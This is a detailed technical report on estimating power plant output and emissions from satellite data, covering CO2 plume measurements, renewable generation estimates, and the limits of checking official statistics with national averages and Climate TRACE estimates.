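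OCO-3 made repeated measurements more practical. Its movable mirror lets it map an area of about 80 by 80 kilometers in two minutes. The space station also passes over at a different time each day, whereas OCO-2 always passes around the early afternoon. But the station's orbit limits the instrument to latitudes below about 52 degrees, so Bełchatów is only just within range and most of Russia is outside it.

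Nassar and colleagues combined the 2017 overpass with nine from OCO-3 between April 2020 and June 2022. Their estimates broadly tracked the plant's reported hourly generation, and nine of the ten agreed with the expected emissions within the uncertainties. But the team calculated the expected emissions by multiplying reported generation by the average ratio of its own satellite estimates to that generation. The comparison can therefore show whether the estimates followed changes in output, but not whether they were too high or too low overall. The average ratio was 0.99 tonnes per MWh, 16% below the factor from the plant's own reports.

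Fuentes Andrade and colleagues ran a better test of the absolute level, because they took the emission factor from reported data. They found 94 OCO-3 maps of Bełchatów between July 2019 and November 2022. Only 14 had enough good measurements, and nine of those passed the remaining checks. For eight of the nine overpasses, the satellite estimate agreed within the uncertainties with the one calculated from hourly generation. The correlation between the two sets was 0.92, and the satellite estimates were lower by 2.8 million tonnes a year on average, or roughly a tenth.

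The mean uncertainty of a single estimate was 5.8 million tonnes a year, or 22%. (Each estimate describes only the one to three hours before the overpass, and the team scaled it to a year for convenience.) At 1.18 tonnes per MWh, that uncertainty equals 4.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or about 560 MW of steady output. At 1.1 tonnes per MWh, a reasonable figure for lignite plants in general, it would be about 600 MW. One overpass therefore can't reliably show whether Bełchatów is running at 3 GW or 3.5 GW.

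Only the October 9, 2021 overpass disagreed: the satellite estimate corresponds to about 1.1 GW, but reported generation was 1.9 GW. The plume was weak and the map had many gaps, so the software probably missed part of the plume's width.

The two teams analyzed eight of the same overpasses and got compatible results for six. For June 20, 2021, Nassar and colleagues' estimate converts to about 1.0 GW, and Fuentes Andrade and colleagues' to 1.7 GW. The uncertainties also differ. For April 17, 2020, Nassar and colleagues gave about 4% and Fuentes Andrade and colleagues 32%. The 4% figure is hard to believe, because the Gaussian plume fitted that image poorly and the team had to ignore the 8 kilometers nearest the plant.

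The mass-balance results also depended heavily on NO2. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues used TROPOMI images to outline the plume before measuring the CO2 inside it. When they searched a wide wedge downwind of the plant instead, the correlation with reported generation fell from 0.92 to 0.26, because the software identified other patches of high CO2 as the plume. Including the measurements that NASA flags as poor also lowered the correlation, to 0.45. Many of those measurements showed high CO2 over the open-pit mine next to the plant.

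### Imaging spectrometers

Smaller pixels make a plume stand out more because they contain less of the clean air around it. Near the stack, the plume from the 1 GW coal plant in the earlier example might be 300 meters wide. It would then add about 11 ppm to the column, compared with 1.6 ppm when averaged over a pixel 2 kilometers wide. PRISMA, an Italian satellite launched in 2019, carries an imaging spectrometer with 30-meter pixels. It measures the spectrum in much less detail than OCO-3, so each pixel has a typical error of 3.3 ppm, but a plume near the stack can cover hundreds of pixels.

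Cusworth, Thorpe and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Two years of satellite-based carbon dioxide emission quantification*. They requested PRISMA images of more than 30 coal plants throughout 2021 and 2022 and obtained 210 clear views of individual plants. An analyst could see a CO2 plume in 104 of those views.

The other 106 views are hard to interpret, because a missing plume may mean that the plant was off, that it was running at low power, or that the satellite failed to detect the plume. PRISMA detects plumes more easily over bright ground and under a high sun, so it has no single detection limit. Cusworth and colleagues tried to predict which images would show a plume from factors including the lighting, the wind and the plant's usual emissions. Their model identified 69% of the images with plumes, but 40% of the plumes it predicted did not appear. One likely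 reason is that the team had no daily operating records for most plants outside the US.

Researchers compared estimates from the PRISMA satellite with 12 readings from stack monitors at five American plants. One estimate was off by 69%, and the other 11 by an average of 27%. At a plant generating 1 GW, a 27% error is 270 MW. The researchers had chosen the thresholds that separate plume from background to fit these same 12 readings, so the error at other plants is probably larger.

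The error appears to be much larger at Matimba, a coal plant in South Africa. PRISMA gave seven estimates between 300 and 1,040 tonnes of CO2 an hour. They fell when reported generation fell, which is encouraging, but they are implausibly low. On each day PRISMA imaged the plant, Matimba generated at least 47,000 MWh, an average of nearly 2,000 MW. At 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, that would release about 1,760 tonnes an hour, well above even the highest estimate. Converting the satellite figures to electricity would therefore have greatly understated the plant's output.

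PRISMA is better than OCO-2 at showing which plant a plume comes from. Medupi, another large coal plant, is only 7 kilometers from Matimba, and PRISMA recorded a separate plume from each. OCO-2 had passed tens of kilometers downwind, where the plumes would have merged. Merged plumes are a common problem in coal regions. *Building a bridge* used six OCO-3 maps, together with TROPOMI's NO2 images, to estimate emissions from six power stations in South Africa's Highveld, where several large plants stand close together.

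Estimates for two plants at Mundra in India, less than 3 kilometers apart, show how far results can diverge. PRISMA and OCO-3 both observed the plants on April 9, 2022, less than two hours apart. The PRISMA estimates for the two plants add up to 1,600 tonnes an hour. From the OCO-3 map, Cusworth and colleagues calculated 5,500 tonnes an hour with a Gaussian plume and 3,000 with a method based on the total CO2 in the plume. They preferred the lower OCO-3 figure because the plume wasn't bell-shaped. The map also included other industry nearby. At 0.9 tonnes per MWh, the PRISMA total corresponds to 1.8 GW, and the OCO-3 figures correspond to 6.1 and 3.3 GW.

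Newer imaging spectrometers can add observations. Germany launched EnMAP in 2022, and Tanager-1, which Planet Labs built for the Carbon Mapper coalition, launched in 2024. A third, NASA's EMIT, is on the space station with OCO-3, so the two can observe a plume at almost the same moment. *Unveiling Emissions* compares a few of these shared observations.

### Smaller plants and machine learning

Most power plants are much smaller than Bełchatów. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), OCO-2 and OCO-3 have difficulty detecting coal plants below 900 MW and gas plants below 600 MW, which make up 94% of coal plants and 97% of gas plants. The academy's AIRCAS institute reported that, in a study of 1,060 American power plants, existing satellites captured only 29% of total emissions.

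Gas plants are harder to detect than coal plants of the same size because they emit less than half as much CO2 per MWh. In a wind of 5 meters per second, a 1 GW gas plant adds about 0.7 ppm to a pixel 2 kilometers wide, even if the plume's full width falls inside it. Nassar, Moeini and colleagues (2024) studied weaker sources in *Quantifying CO2 emissions from smaller anthropogenic point sources*, using OCO-3 maps and OCO-2's target mode, in which the satellite points at one chosen site as it passes.

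Machine learning can also extract more information from weak plumes. *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* describes a neural network that estimates a plant's emissions from maps of CO2, NO2 and wind. Its median error was 14% on simulated images of plants in and around eastern Germany and 47% on satellite data for 71 plants in Saudi Arabia.

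The German plants are larger, which explains some of the difference, but the Saudi data also had serious gaps. The researchers used a separate model to fill in the CO2 maps for days and places that OCO-2 and OCO-3 hadn't measured. They had only annual emissions for each plant, so they estimated the daily figures that the network learned to predict. An error of 47% therefore partly reflects disagreement between two sets of estimates. The network learned from plants with known emissions, so the method still depends on reported data.

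### Too few overpasses for an annual figure

A satellite can measure a plant accurately at noon on one day in June and still give a poor estimate of its annual output. If the overpasses are spread randomly over the year and their errors are independent, the error of the annual average is approximately

√(measurement error² + variation in output²) ÷ √(number of overpasses)

Suppose a plant generates 28.6 TWh a year, as in the earlier Bełchatów example, and its output typically varies by 30% around the average. The table compares overpasses with a 22% measurement error to overpasses with none.

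| Usable overpasses a year | Annual error with 22% measurement error | Annual error with perfect measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% (7.5 TWh) | 21% (6.1 TWh) |
| 5 | 17% (4.8 TWh) | 13% (3.8 TWh) |
| 10 | 12% (3.4 TWh) | 9% (2.7 TWh) |
| 40 | 6% (1.7 TWh) | 5% (1.4 TWh) |

With only a few overpasses, better instruments alone would do little to improve the output estimate. Going from two overpasses to ten reduces the estimate's error much more than eliminating measurement error does.

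Of the nine usable overpasses at Bełchatów, two were in 2020, five in 2021 and two in 2022. Three of the five in 2021 were on consecutive days in June and the other two on consecutive days in October, so they provide less information than five dates spaced further apart would. None of the nine fell between mid-October and early April, when demand for heating and lighting is highest.

Plants that start and stop unpredictably need even more observations. Nassar and colleagues cite an analysis of American plants, which found that an annual error of 10% would require 41 overpasses a year, even if each overpass had an error of only 10%. Cusworth and colleagues say an error below 14% would require nearly 30 a year with an instrument like PRISMA. They obtained an average of six images per plant in two years, and no more than 15 of any plant.

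Averaging several overpasses has sometimes worked well. In earlier work that Nassar and colleagues describe, estimates from eight overpasses of American plants differed from reported emissions by an average of 15.1%, but their total differed by only 0.8%. At Bełchatów, both teams' estimates were lower overall than reported emissions, by roughly 10% and 16%. If that reflects a bias in the method, averaging more overpasses won't remove it.

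### The satellites in late 2026

OCO-2 and OCO-3 are still the main sources of data for measuring power plant plumes, though they came close to being shut down. Inside Climate News' *Will NASA Kill a Pair of Critical Climate Satellites?* describes a US budget proposal for 2026 that threatened both missions, although a 2023 review had found OCO-2 in "excellent condition" with enough fuel to last until 2040. On August 14, 2026, NASA signed agreements for Caltech to operate both instruments for up to five years while NASA keeps ownership (NASA, 2026). Caltech was due to take over in the autumn and says the data will stay public.

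In 2022, Nassar and colleagues expected four new missions within three or four years. NASA canceled one of them, GeoCarb, later that year. Japan's GOSAT-GW and France's MicroCarb both launched in 2025. GOSAT-GW is more promising for power plants because it measures NO2 as well as CO2 and can map selected areas with pixels of 1 to 3 kilometers. The footprints of the earlier GOSAT satellites were far too coarse for most plumes, at about 80 square kilometers each with wide gaps between them.

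The fourth mission, Europe's CO2M, is the most important for this purpose. Nassar and colleagues expected it to launch in 2025 or 2026, but *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite* (2026) gives late 2027 as the earliest launch date for its first satellite.

CO2M will consist of two or three satellites, each mapping a strip 250 kilometers wide with pixels of about 2 kilometers. Each will cover about 50 times as much land as OCO-2 or OCO-3. The satellites will measure NO2 at the same moment as CO2, so the wind won't move the plume between the two images. At Bełchatów, the gap between the OCO-3 and TROPOMI images was as long as four hours. Another instrument will measure haze, which should reduce false differences in the background.

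Three CO2M satellites would pass over a site near the equator about 100 times a year, assuming each makes 14.5 orbits a day. If 60% of the passes are too cloudy to use, the remaining 40 would give an annual error of about 6% under the assumptions in the table. But only about a tenth of OCO-3's maps of Bełchatów were usable. At that rate, CO2M would have ten usable passes a year, and the error would be 12%.

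CO2M will still have trouble with efficient gas plants. Its target precision is 0.7 ppm, about as much as a 1 GW gas plant adds to a single pixel in a moderate wind. With a coal plant, the NO2 image can show where to look for such a faint signal, but a gas plant with SCR may have no detectable NO2 plume.

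## Estimating hydro, wind and solar output

Even perfect measurements of every smokestack would miss hydro, wind and solar plants, which have no exhaust. These plants supplied about 31% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to *World* (2026) by the energy think tank Ember. Nuclear plants, which do release heat, supplied another 9%.

The share differs greatly between countries. The table uses 2025 figures from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026).

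| | Hydro | Wind | Solar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 14% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 31% |
| Brazil | 52% | 15.7% | 11.8% | About 80% |
| China | 13% | 11% | 11.1% | 35% |
| Russia | 17% | Under 1% with solar | Under 1% with wind | About 18% |

In Russia, an analyst could in principle estimate most generation from exhaust and reactor heat. In Brazil, exhaust accounts for only about a fifth.

Output from these plants varies with the weather, so it can't be assumed to stay the same from year to year. In 2025, hydro output fell by 11 terawatt-hours (TWh) in Russia and 25 TWh in Brazil. An analyst who reused the 2024 figure for either country would have overestimated its output by more than a 1 GW load uses in a year.

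### Solar panels

Analysts estimate a solar plant's output from the size of its panels and the sunlight that reaches them:

output = panel area × sunlight per square meter × efficiency × (1 − losses)

To estimate a solar farm's output, analysts measure its area on satellite images and estimate the sunlight it receives using geostationary weather satellites, which photograph the clouds every 10 to 15 minutes. Software calculates how much light would reach the ground under a clear sky, reduces it according to how bright the clouds look from above, and adjusts the result for the tilt of the panels. Analysts also account for losses from heat, dirt, wiring and the inverters that convert the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current.

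Manufacturers rate panels under sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter. At 20% efficiency, a square meter of panel produces 200 watts, so a 100 MW site has 500,000 square meters of panels. If each square meter receives 2,000 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year and losses are 15%, annual output is

500,000 × 2,000 × 0.20 × 0.85 = 170 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.17 TWh

This is a capacity factor of 19%. If the panels were 22% efficient, the same area would produce 10% more, and an analyst would have trouble telling the two kinds of panel apart from orbit.

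In *Global Renewables Watch*, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the first step, finding the panels and estimating their capacity. They trained neural networks to recognize solar farms and onshore wind turbines in PlanetScope images and found 86,410 solar installations worldwide. To convert area to capacity, they assumed 51.5 MW per square kilometer for sites built before 2019, rising to 65.9 MW for those built from 2022 onward.

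The solar estimates accounted for 96% of the variation between countries in 2023 capacity figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which relies largely on governments, utilities and grid operators. But the estimated world total was 574.5 GW, or roughly 40%, below IRENA's. The 96% score doesn't penalize an error that is the same percentage in every country, so a method that found exactly 60% of each country's panels would score 100%.

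Much of the shortfall probably comes from small installations, because the team looked only for sites larger than 10,000 square meters. That excludes nearly all home rooftops, and rooftops made up about half of the solar capacity the EU added in 2025. Finer images can help. *What you get is not always what you see* (2019) describes software that outlines individual arrays, groups the panels on each building and estimates capacity from panel area. But rooftop solar is growing so fast that existing monitoring methods have difficulty keeping up, according to *Retrieval-Guided Photovoltaic Inventory Estimation from Satellite Imagery for Distribution Grid Planning* (2026).

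Official statistics can also omit rooftop solar. India's reported solar generation leaves out some small systems, so Fulghum and colleagues estimate what those systems generate. They attribute 22 TWh of India's 53 TWh increase in solar generation in 2025 to rooftops and other small installations. When a country's official total omits such systems, a higher satellite estimate may well be more accurate.

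Construction dates also matter where capacity is growing quickly. Robinson and colleagues dated each site by the first quarterly image in which it appeared, but a finished solar farm may wait months for a grid connection. China added 378 GW of panels in 2025. Assuming that they all started generating a month earlier than they did would make the estimate for the year about 33 TWh too high, at an assumed capacity factor of 12%.

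Robinson and colleagues tested only capacity, so errors in estimating sunlight, efficiency and losses would add to the errors they found. Capacity figures can also be ambiguous, because some countries report the capacity of the panels and others report the capacity of the grid connection. Panel capacity is typically 1.2 to 1.3 times grid connection capacity.

### Wind turbines

For wind, analysts locate the turbines, take the wind speed from a weather model and look up the output on a power curve, which gives a turbine's output at each wind speed. At moderate speeds, the curve roughly follows

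power = ½ × air density × rotor area × wind speed³ × efficiency

Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a small error in speed becomes a large error in power. A turbine with a rotor 100 meters across and an efficiency of 40% produces about 0.66 MW in a wind of 7 meters per second. If the model overestimates the wind speed by 10%, giving 7.7 meters per second, the estimated output is 0.88 MW, which is 33% too high.

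Over a year, the error is usually smaller than that. Most turbines reach full power at around 12 meters per second, and above that speed a moderate error in wind speed doesn't change the estimated output.

Wind farms rarely publish wind measurements, so analysts depend on weather models. These models average the wind over cells that can be many kilometers wide, which smooths out the ridges where developers prefer to build. Analysts also have to adjust the wind speed to rotor height and account for turbines that slow the wind for those behind them. *A database of hourly wind speed and modeled generation* provides estimates for American wind plants from three weather models and warns that such models vary in quality. If a model overstates wind speeds across a region, the output estimates for all the wind farms there will tend to be too high.

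Wind turbines are easier to find than solar panels. In tests, Robinson and colleagues' model found 82% of the turbines, and 91% of its detections were correct. The true figures may be higher, because some of the test's map labels were wrong or out of date.

Capacity was harder to estimate. The team assumed 3 MW for each of the 375,197 turbines it found, which made its world total for onshore wind 181.4 GW, or about a fifth, higher than IRENA's. An average of about 2.5 MW would have matched IRENA's total. A single average also misses repowering, in which owners replace old turbines with more powerful ones, often on the same site.

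Another satellite-based map, Satlas, was only 12.9 GW above IRENA's total for wind power, partly because two errors offset each other. Its onshore estimate was 51.2 GW too high, so its offshore estimate must have been about 38 GW too low.

Estimating output from capacity alone can also get the direction of change wrong. The EU's wind capacity grew by 6% in 2024 and again in 2025, yet its wind generation fell by 2.5% in 2025 because the start of the year was unusually calm.

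### Curtailment

Sunlight and wind determine how much a solar or wind plant could generate, but grid operators tell some plants to reduce their output when power lines are full or demand is low, a practice called curtailment.

A curtailed solar farm looks the same as one at full output. Its panels run slightly warmer because the energy they don't deliver as electricity stays in them as heat, but air temperature and wind also change their temperature. A curtailed wind farm may stop some of its turbines, but one image can't show how long they were still or whether they were under repair instead.

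Fulghum and colleagues note that rising curtailment is limiting wind and solar generation in Brazil, where the two produced 207 TWh in 2025. If operators had curtailed 5% of potential output, a weather-based estimate would be 218 TWh, or 11 TWh too high. Curtailment can only raise such estimates above actual output, so it is also a shared error.

### Reservoirs

A hydro plant's output depends on how much water passes through its turbines and how far the water falls, a height called the head:

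power = water density × gravity × flow × head × efficiency

If 500 cubic meters of water per second fall 100 meters through turbines that are 90% efficient, the plant produces 1,000 × 9.81 × 500 × 100 × 0.9 watts, or 441 MW.

The flow depends on human decisions as well as the weather. *Hydropower Modelling New database and methodology*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, points out that a reservoir's operator decides when to generate. Without operating records, researchers often have to assume what the operator does. For Cambodia's dams, *PowNet* (2019) estimated the inflow from rainfall and the area draining into each reservoir, then assumed that operators released water to maximize generation.

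Satellites can replace some of that assumption with measurements, because water that enters a reservoir has to stay there, evaporate or leave:

outflow = inflow − increase in storage − evaporation

Analysts can estimate the change in storage from the reservoir's area, measured in ordinary or radar images, or from its water level, measured with an altimeter. An altimeter times the echo of a radar or laser pulse. Area works poorly in steep valleys, where the water can rise a long way without spreading much. Older altimeters measure level to within centimeters in good conditions, but only directly below the satellite, so they miss most reservoirs. SWOT, a satellite launched in December 2022, measures the level across a wide strip, even through cloud.

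*Multi-Satellite Tracking of Surface Water Storage Change* (Das and Hossain, 2025) used records from 245 reservoirs in five countries to compare SWOT with an older method that combines area measurements from several satellites. SWOT observed a typical reservoir every 10 days, and the older method every 3 days. SWOT tracked changes in storage much better, but its errors in the absolute amount of water were about as large as the older method's.

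Most of SWOT's error came from the curve that converts water level into volume. The team had derived it from a space shuttle radar map of the terrain, which didn't show the parts of reservoir beds that were already under water. With curves from local measurements, the errors fell nearly tenfold, but the operator usually holds those measurements.

Storage may still be easier to estimate than inflow. The older method's typical error in monthly storage was about 40 million cubic meters. An error of that size in the monthly change would shift the estimated output by about 14 MW at a head of 100 meters. In the earlier example, a 20% error in the inflow would shift it by 88 MW.

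Researchers have also begun to estimate the flows from satellites. USGS's *Estimates of Lake Inflow and Outflow Discharge Derived from SWOT Satellite Data* (2025) covers 1,061 North American lakes, and *ResORR* models the flow of dammed rivers from satellite data on reservoirs and rainfall. The Byrd Center's *SWOT Satellite Delivers First Global Estimates of River Discharge* reports that SWOT captured the timing and variability of the flow when checked against gauges on 65 stretches of river. An analyst needs more than that, because a flow estimate can rise and fall at the right times and still be much too high.

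These methods are most useful where operators publish little. *Satellite observations reveal thirteen years of reservoir filling* reconstructs the monthly storage of the ten largest reservoirs on China's Lancang River, the upper Mekong. Two of them hold about 85% of the storage in the river basin, so an analyst could track most of the stored water by monitoring those two.

The head is often uncertain too. *Global dataset combining open-source hydropower plant and reservoir data* (Shah, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a published head for only 69% of 7,775 plants, and the sources defined head in different ways. The head also falls as a reservoir empties. If it drops from 100 meters to 80, the same flow produces 20% less power.

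### Run-of-river plants and spilled water

Run-of-river plants use a river's natural flow and store little or no water. With no change in storage to measure, an analyst has to estimate the river's flow directly. These plants make up 248.5 GW of the 1,096 GW in Shah and colleagues' dataset, and a growing number of Brazil's hydro plants are run-of-river.

Where there are no gauges, river width can serve as a rough guide. McCarthy, Gomez-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and modeling hydrologic conditions in Ukraine for hydropower generation*, measured it at seven places in Ukraine between 2013 and 2023. Their 144 images, about two per place per year, are far too few to follow a plant's output from month to month, and they could check only one place against a gauge.

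Spilled water causes errors at both kinds of plant. During floods, or when demand is low, operators let some water bypass the turbines. Suppose 400 cubic meters per second leave the reservoir in the earlier example, but 100 go over the spillway. The plant produces 265 MW, but an estimate based on total outflow would be 353 MW. An image may show white water below the spillway, but it can't reliably show how much is flowing. *Forty-year hydropower generation reanalysis for Conterminous United States* (Turner, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides daily releases adjusted for spill at American dams, but few countries publish such detailed records.

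The most direct test of hydro estimates gave poor results. *Monthly hydropower prediction at plant scale in data-scarce regions* describes models that predict a plant's output from its capacity, the river's flow and, for monthly estimates, the reservoir's area. The researchers scored them with the Kling-Gupta efficiency, on which a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting a plant's true average scores about −0.41. At American plants, the two monthly models had median scores of −0.08 and 0.12. At European plants, where only annual data were available, the scores were −0.16 and −0.68.

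The thesis suggests using the predictions for groups of plants instead. That may work, but median scores near zero don't show that the errors cancel.

Good data for such tests are scarce even in the United States. About 90% of some 1,500 American hydro plants report their output only once a year (Turner, Voisin and Nelson, 2022, *Revised monthly energy generation estimates for 1,500 hydroelectric power plants*). The government publishes monthly figures for those plants, but it estimates them from the seasonal pattern at other plants in the region.

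### Statistical estimates

An analyst can also estimate a plant's output without any satellite. The World Resources Institute does this with statistical models, using inputs such as the plant's size, its fuel and the country's average generation per megawatt for that fuel. It found that separate models for each fuel gave more accurate results for hydro, wind and solar plants. Gas estimates also improved, but their errors remained high.

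The national average is the input that depends on official statistics, because calculating it requires a country's total generation and capacity for each fuel. Suppose a country reports 200 TWh from 150 GW of solar panels, or 1,333 MWh per megawatt. A simple version of the method would give an estimate of 0.13 TWh for a 100 MW site, compared with 0.17 TWh in the earlier calculation from sunlight. If the country had understated its solar generation by 10%, the estimate for every site would be about 10% too low, and the estimates would add up to the understated total.

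The plant details also come largely from official sources. WRI's *Global Power Plant Database* (2018) draws on government ministries and utilities, among others. The last version, *Global Power Plant Database* (2021), lists nearly 35,000 plants with about 72% of the world's capacity, but its generation estimates stop at 2017, and WRI no longer maintains it. It omits plants below 1 MW, which excludes almost all rooftop solar.

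Average capacity factors go out of date. Brazil's hydro plants ran at a capacity factor of more than 55% in the early 2010s but only about 40% in 2025. Using 55% for 2025 would overestimate their output by more than a third.

Estimates for individual plants can also be inaccurate. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimated that the annual generation figures in CARMA, its older database of power plants, were within 20% of the true value in only 45% of cases.

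For a typical plant in a country with honest statistics, a recent national average may still be more accurate than an estimate calculated from sunlight or wind, because the average reflects losses from curtailment, breakdowns and dirty panels. But the average can't be used to check whether the national total is wrong.

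## How much of the estimate still depends on reported data

Climate TRACE uses national averages to estimate the output of most of the world's fossil-fuel plants. According to Lancellotti and colleagues, only 4% of plants have the cooling towers or wet FGD stacks that its plume models need. These are mostly large plants, and they produce about 43% of the carbon dioxide (CO2) from power plants that burn fuels other than biomass. The other plants produce more than half of the CO2, and Climate TRACE estimates their output without images, by multiplying each plant's capacity by the average capacity factor for its fuel and country.

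The plume models also depend on reported data, but mostly from other countries. This matters when checking a government's own figures. If a model trained on American plants estimates a Chinese plant's output, Chinese statistics have little influence on the result. But an estimate that uses China's average capacity factor will be wrong if the national total is false.

### Who supplies each input

The table lists the inputs described in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*.

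| Input | Main suppliers | Does it come from the country examined? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant locations | Global Energy Monitor, WRI; EIA for US plants | Partly, but images can confirm it |
| Capacities and operating dates | Global Energy Monitor, WRI, S&P Global; EIA for US plants | Mostly |
| Cooling and exhaust treatment | S&P Global; EIA for US plants | Partly, but images can confirm some of it |
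| Hourly generation for training | Regulators and grid operators in the US, Europe and Australia | Not outside those places |
| Typical emission factors | US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), European Commission | Not outside the US and Europe |
| National adjustments to emission factors | International Energy Agency | Yes |
| Average capacity factors | EIA and Ember | Yes |

Outside the US, no single list of plants had everything the team needed, so the team merged several and settled conflicts between them with newspaper articles, press releases and similar sources. Much of this information comes from the plants' owners or the governments that licensed them. S&P Global's database, the main source on cooling and exhaust treatment outside the US, is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check its data.

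Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects worldwide, updates its list of oil and gas plants every January and July. The list includes captive plants, which supply a particular industrial site and may be missing from grid statistics, but it covers only units of at least 50 MW, or 20 MW in the EU and the UK. The 69 temporary turbines that power Colossus 2 average about 26 MW each. A similar site elsewhere could fall below the threshold, depending on how the compilers grouped its turbines.

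A government could also understate the capacity of a visible plant, which would lower a plume estimate by the same percentage. Older editions of the lists offer some protection, because a drop in listed capacity without a visible closure would look suspicious.

Emission factors affect estimates that convert a plant's measured CO2 to electricity, but not estimates of generation from plumes. Climate TRACE starts with a typical emission factor for the fuel and generator type, then multiplies it by a national adjustment based on data from the International Energy Agency, which relies heavily on government statistics.

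This adjustment can carry a false total into a satellite-based estimate. Suppose a country's coal plants emit 900 million tonnes of CO2 and generate 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 0.90 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the government reports its coal use honestly but reports only 950 TWh of generation, the factor calculated from its reports would be 0.947 tonnes per MWh. Even if a satellite measured all 900 million tonnes correctly, dividing by 0.947 would give 950 TWh. An analyst could avoid this by using the typical factor from other countries, but that would ignore real differences in coal quality and plant efficiency.

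### Why a national average can't expose a false total

To calculate an average capacity factor, an analyst divides a country's reported generation from a fuel by what its reported capacity could have produced. Applying that average to every plant and adding up the results gives

estimated total = reported generation × (capacity of the listed plants ÷ reported capacity)

If the total capacity of the listed plants matches the reported capacity, the last term is 1 and the estimate equals the reported total, regardless of how much electricity the plants actually generated.

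Suppose a country's 100 GW of gas plants generate 400 TWh in a year, but the government reports 391.2 TWh to conceal a data center that draws 1 GW all year. The true average capacity factor is 45.7%, and the reported one is 44.7%. An analyst who applies the reported factor to every plant will get 391.2 TWh. Adding more plants or more years of data won't correct the error, because the calculation contains no independent information about output.

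Plume estimates avoid most of this problem, but some remains because Climate TRACE blends them with regional averages before publication. If the two had equal weight, the 2.2% understatement in this example would lower the published figure for a plant with a plume by about 1.1%. The government could also supply the data center entirely from gas plants without plumes, and then even perfect plume estimates would match its figures for the plants with plumes.

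An analyst could replace the national average with one from similar countries, which the government under examination can't manipulate, but this makes the error much larger. For 100 GW of gas plants, the average capacity factors of American combined-cycle plants in 2008 and 2022 (40% and 57%) give 350 and 499 TWh a year. The difference would supply 17 GW of constant demand for a year.

A second database may not help either, because both may have taken their figures from the same government. According to Ember's *Data Methodology*, the think tank compares several sources where it can. But it calculates a country's electricity demand by adding net imports to generation, so its demand figure can't be used to check its generation figure.

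Climate TRACE's country totals can also hide disagreement between its site estimates and official data. According to Lancellotti and colleagues, the coalition generally treats the national figure from an outside inventory as a minimum and uses the sum of its own site estimates if that is higher. Otherwise, it keeps the inventory's figure and spreads the difference across the map, using indicators such as population or night-time lights. For some sectors, it adds up the site estimates without making this comparison.

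This procedure could produce a false confirmation. If the plume models underestimated a country's coal plants because those plants run at high capacity, the sum of the plant estimates could fall below the official total, and the published total would then match the official one exactly. An analyst checking a government's figures should instead use the plant estimates and exclude those based on national averages. Climate TRACE's map makes this somewhat easier because it shows a confidence rating for each estimate, and the ratings are generally lower for estimates that rely on national data.

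Where Climate TRACE has only an annual figure for a site, it divides it among the months using a standard seasonal pattern. Where recent data are missing, it can repeat the value from the same month of an earlier year. If a plant estimated in either way began running harder in March to supply a new load, its monthly figures wouldn't show the change.

### An audit of American plants

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of estimate with American records for 2019 to 2021. The reference was Vulcan-power, a dataset that Gurney's group builds mainly from hourly emissions data and monthly fuel records. The paper discloses that Gurney owns a stake in a company that distributes Vulcan data.

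The two datasets don't share plant identification numbers, so the team matched entries that were located within 50 meters of each other and had similar names. This produced 1,791 matches for 2019, covering about 80% of the American plants in Climate TRACE and 81% of their emissions. Climate TRACE had used images for 65 of these plants and national averages for 1,726.

| Method and year | Plants | Average difference per plant | Standard deviation | Difference in group total |
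|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2019 | 65 | −1.1% | 46.4% | −5.8% |
| Images, 2020 | 62 | −3.1% | 42.1% | −4.5% |
| Images, 2021 | 60 | −0.2% | 38.6% | −6.2% |
| Averages, 2019 | 1,726 | −50.0% | 117.7% | −14.0% |
| Averages, 2020 | 1,698 | −51.3% | 117.0% | −14.2% |
| Averages, 2021 | 1,683 | −47.0% | 114.0% | −14.0% |

A negative number means Climate TRACE's figure was lower. The percentages are relative to the average of the two datasets, so a Climate TRACE estimate 40% below Vulcan-power's is listed as −50%.

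The estimates from images were close to Vulcan-power's on average but often far off at individual plants. In 2019, 28 of the 65 estimates from images were within 20% of Vulcan-power's, compared with only 151 of the 1,726 estimates from national averages.

Gurney and colleagues traced most of the second group's errors to the capacity factors. Climate TRACE used 33% for gas plants, but almost a third of the gas plants in the comparison ran at about 2%. Many American gas plants run only when demand peaks, while others run most of the time, so few are close to the average. For oil plants, Climate TRACE used 14%, but 72% of them ran at about 2%. The coal average was more typical, but common values ranged from 2% to 74%.

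This explanation doesn't fit the minus sign in −50%, because assuming 33% for a plant that really ran at 2% makes the estimate about 16 times too high. The paper's table is also inconsistent. For the 1,726 plants in 2019, it gives the difference between the two totals as −37.1 million tonnes of carbon but the sum of the individual differences as +37.1 million, and the two should be equal. The team may have reversed the sign when it compared individual plants, in which case Climate TRACE's estimates were too high at a typical plant in this group. Either way, the errors were large, and the group total was still 14% too low.

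Gurney and colleagues also argue that a national average can't capture even the fleet's mean behavior, because output is so unevenly distributed among plants. That is a fair objection to a simple average across plants, but an average based on national generation and capacity, like the one in the 2024 plume study, gives the right national total however uneven the plants are. Part of the 14% shortfall probably has other causes, such as errors in the emission factors or the omission of plants the team couldn't match.

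The −1.1% result for plants estimated from images is a poor guide to how the models perform in China or Russia, where they had no local data to train on. Vulcan-power takes much of its data from the same EPA program that supplied Climate TRACE's American training data, and most of the 65 plants were probably in the training set. Climate TRACE trains four versions of each model, each on a different half of the plants, and averages all four to produce its published estimates. The estimate for any training plant therefore includes two versions that were trained on that plant's reported output.

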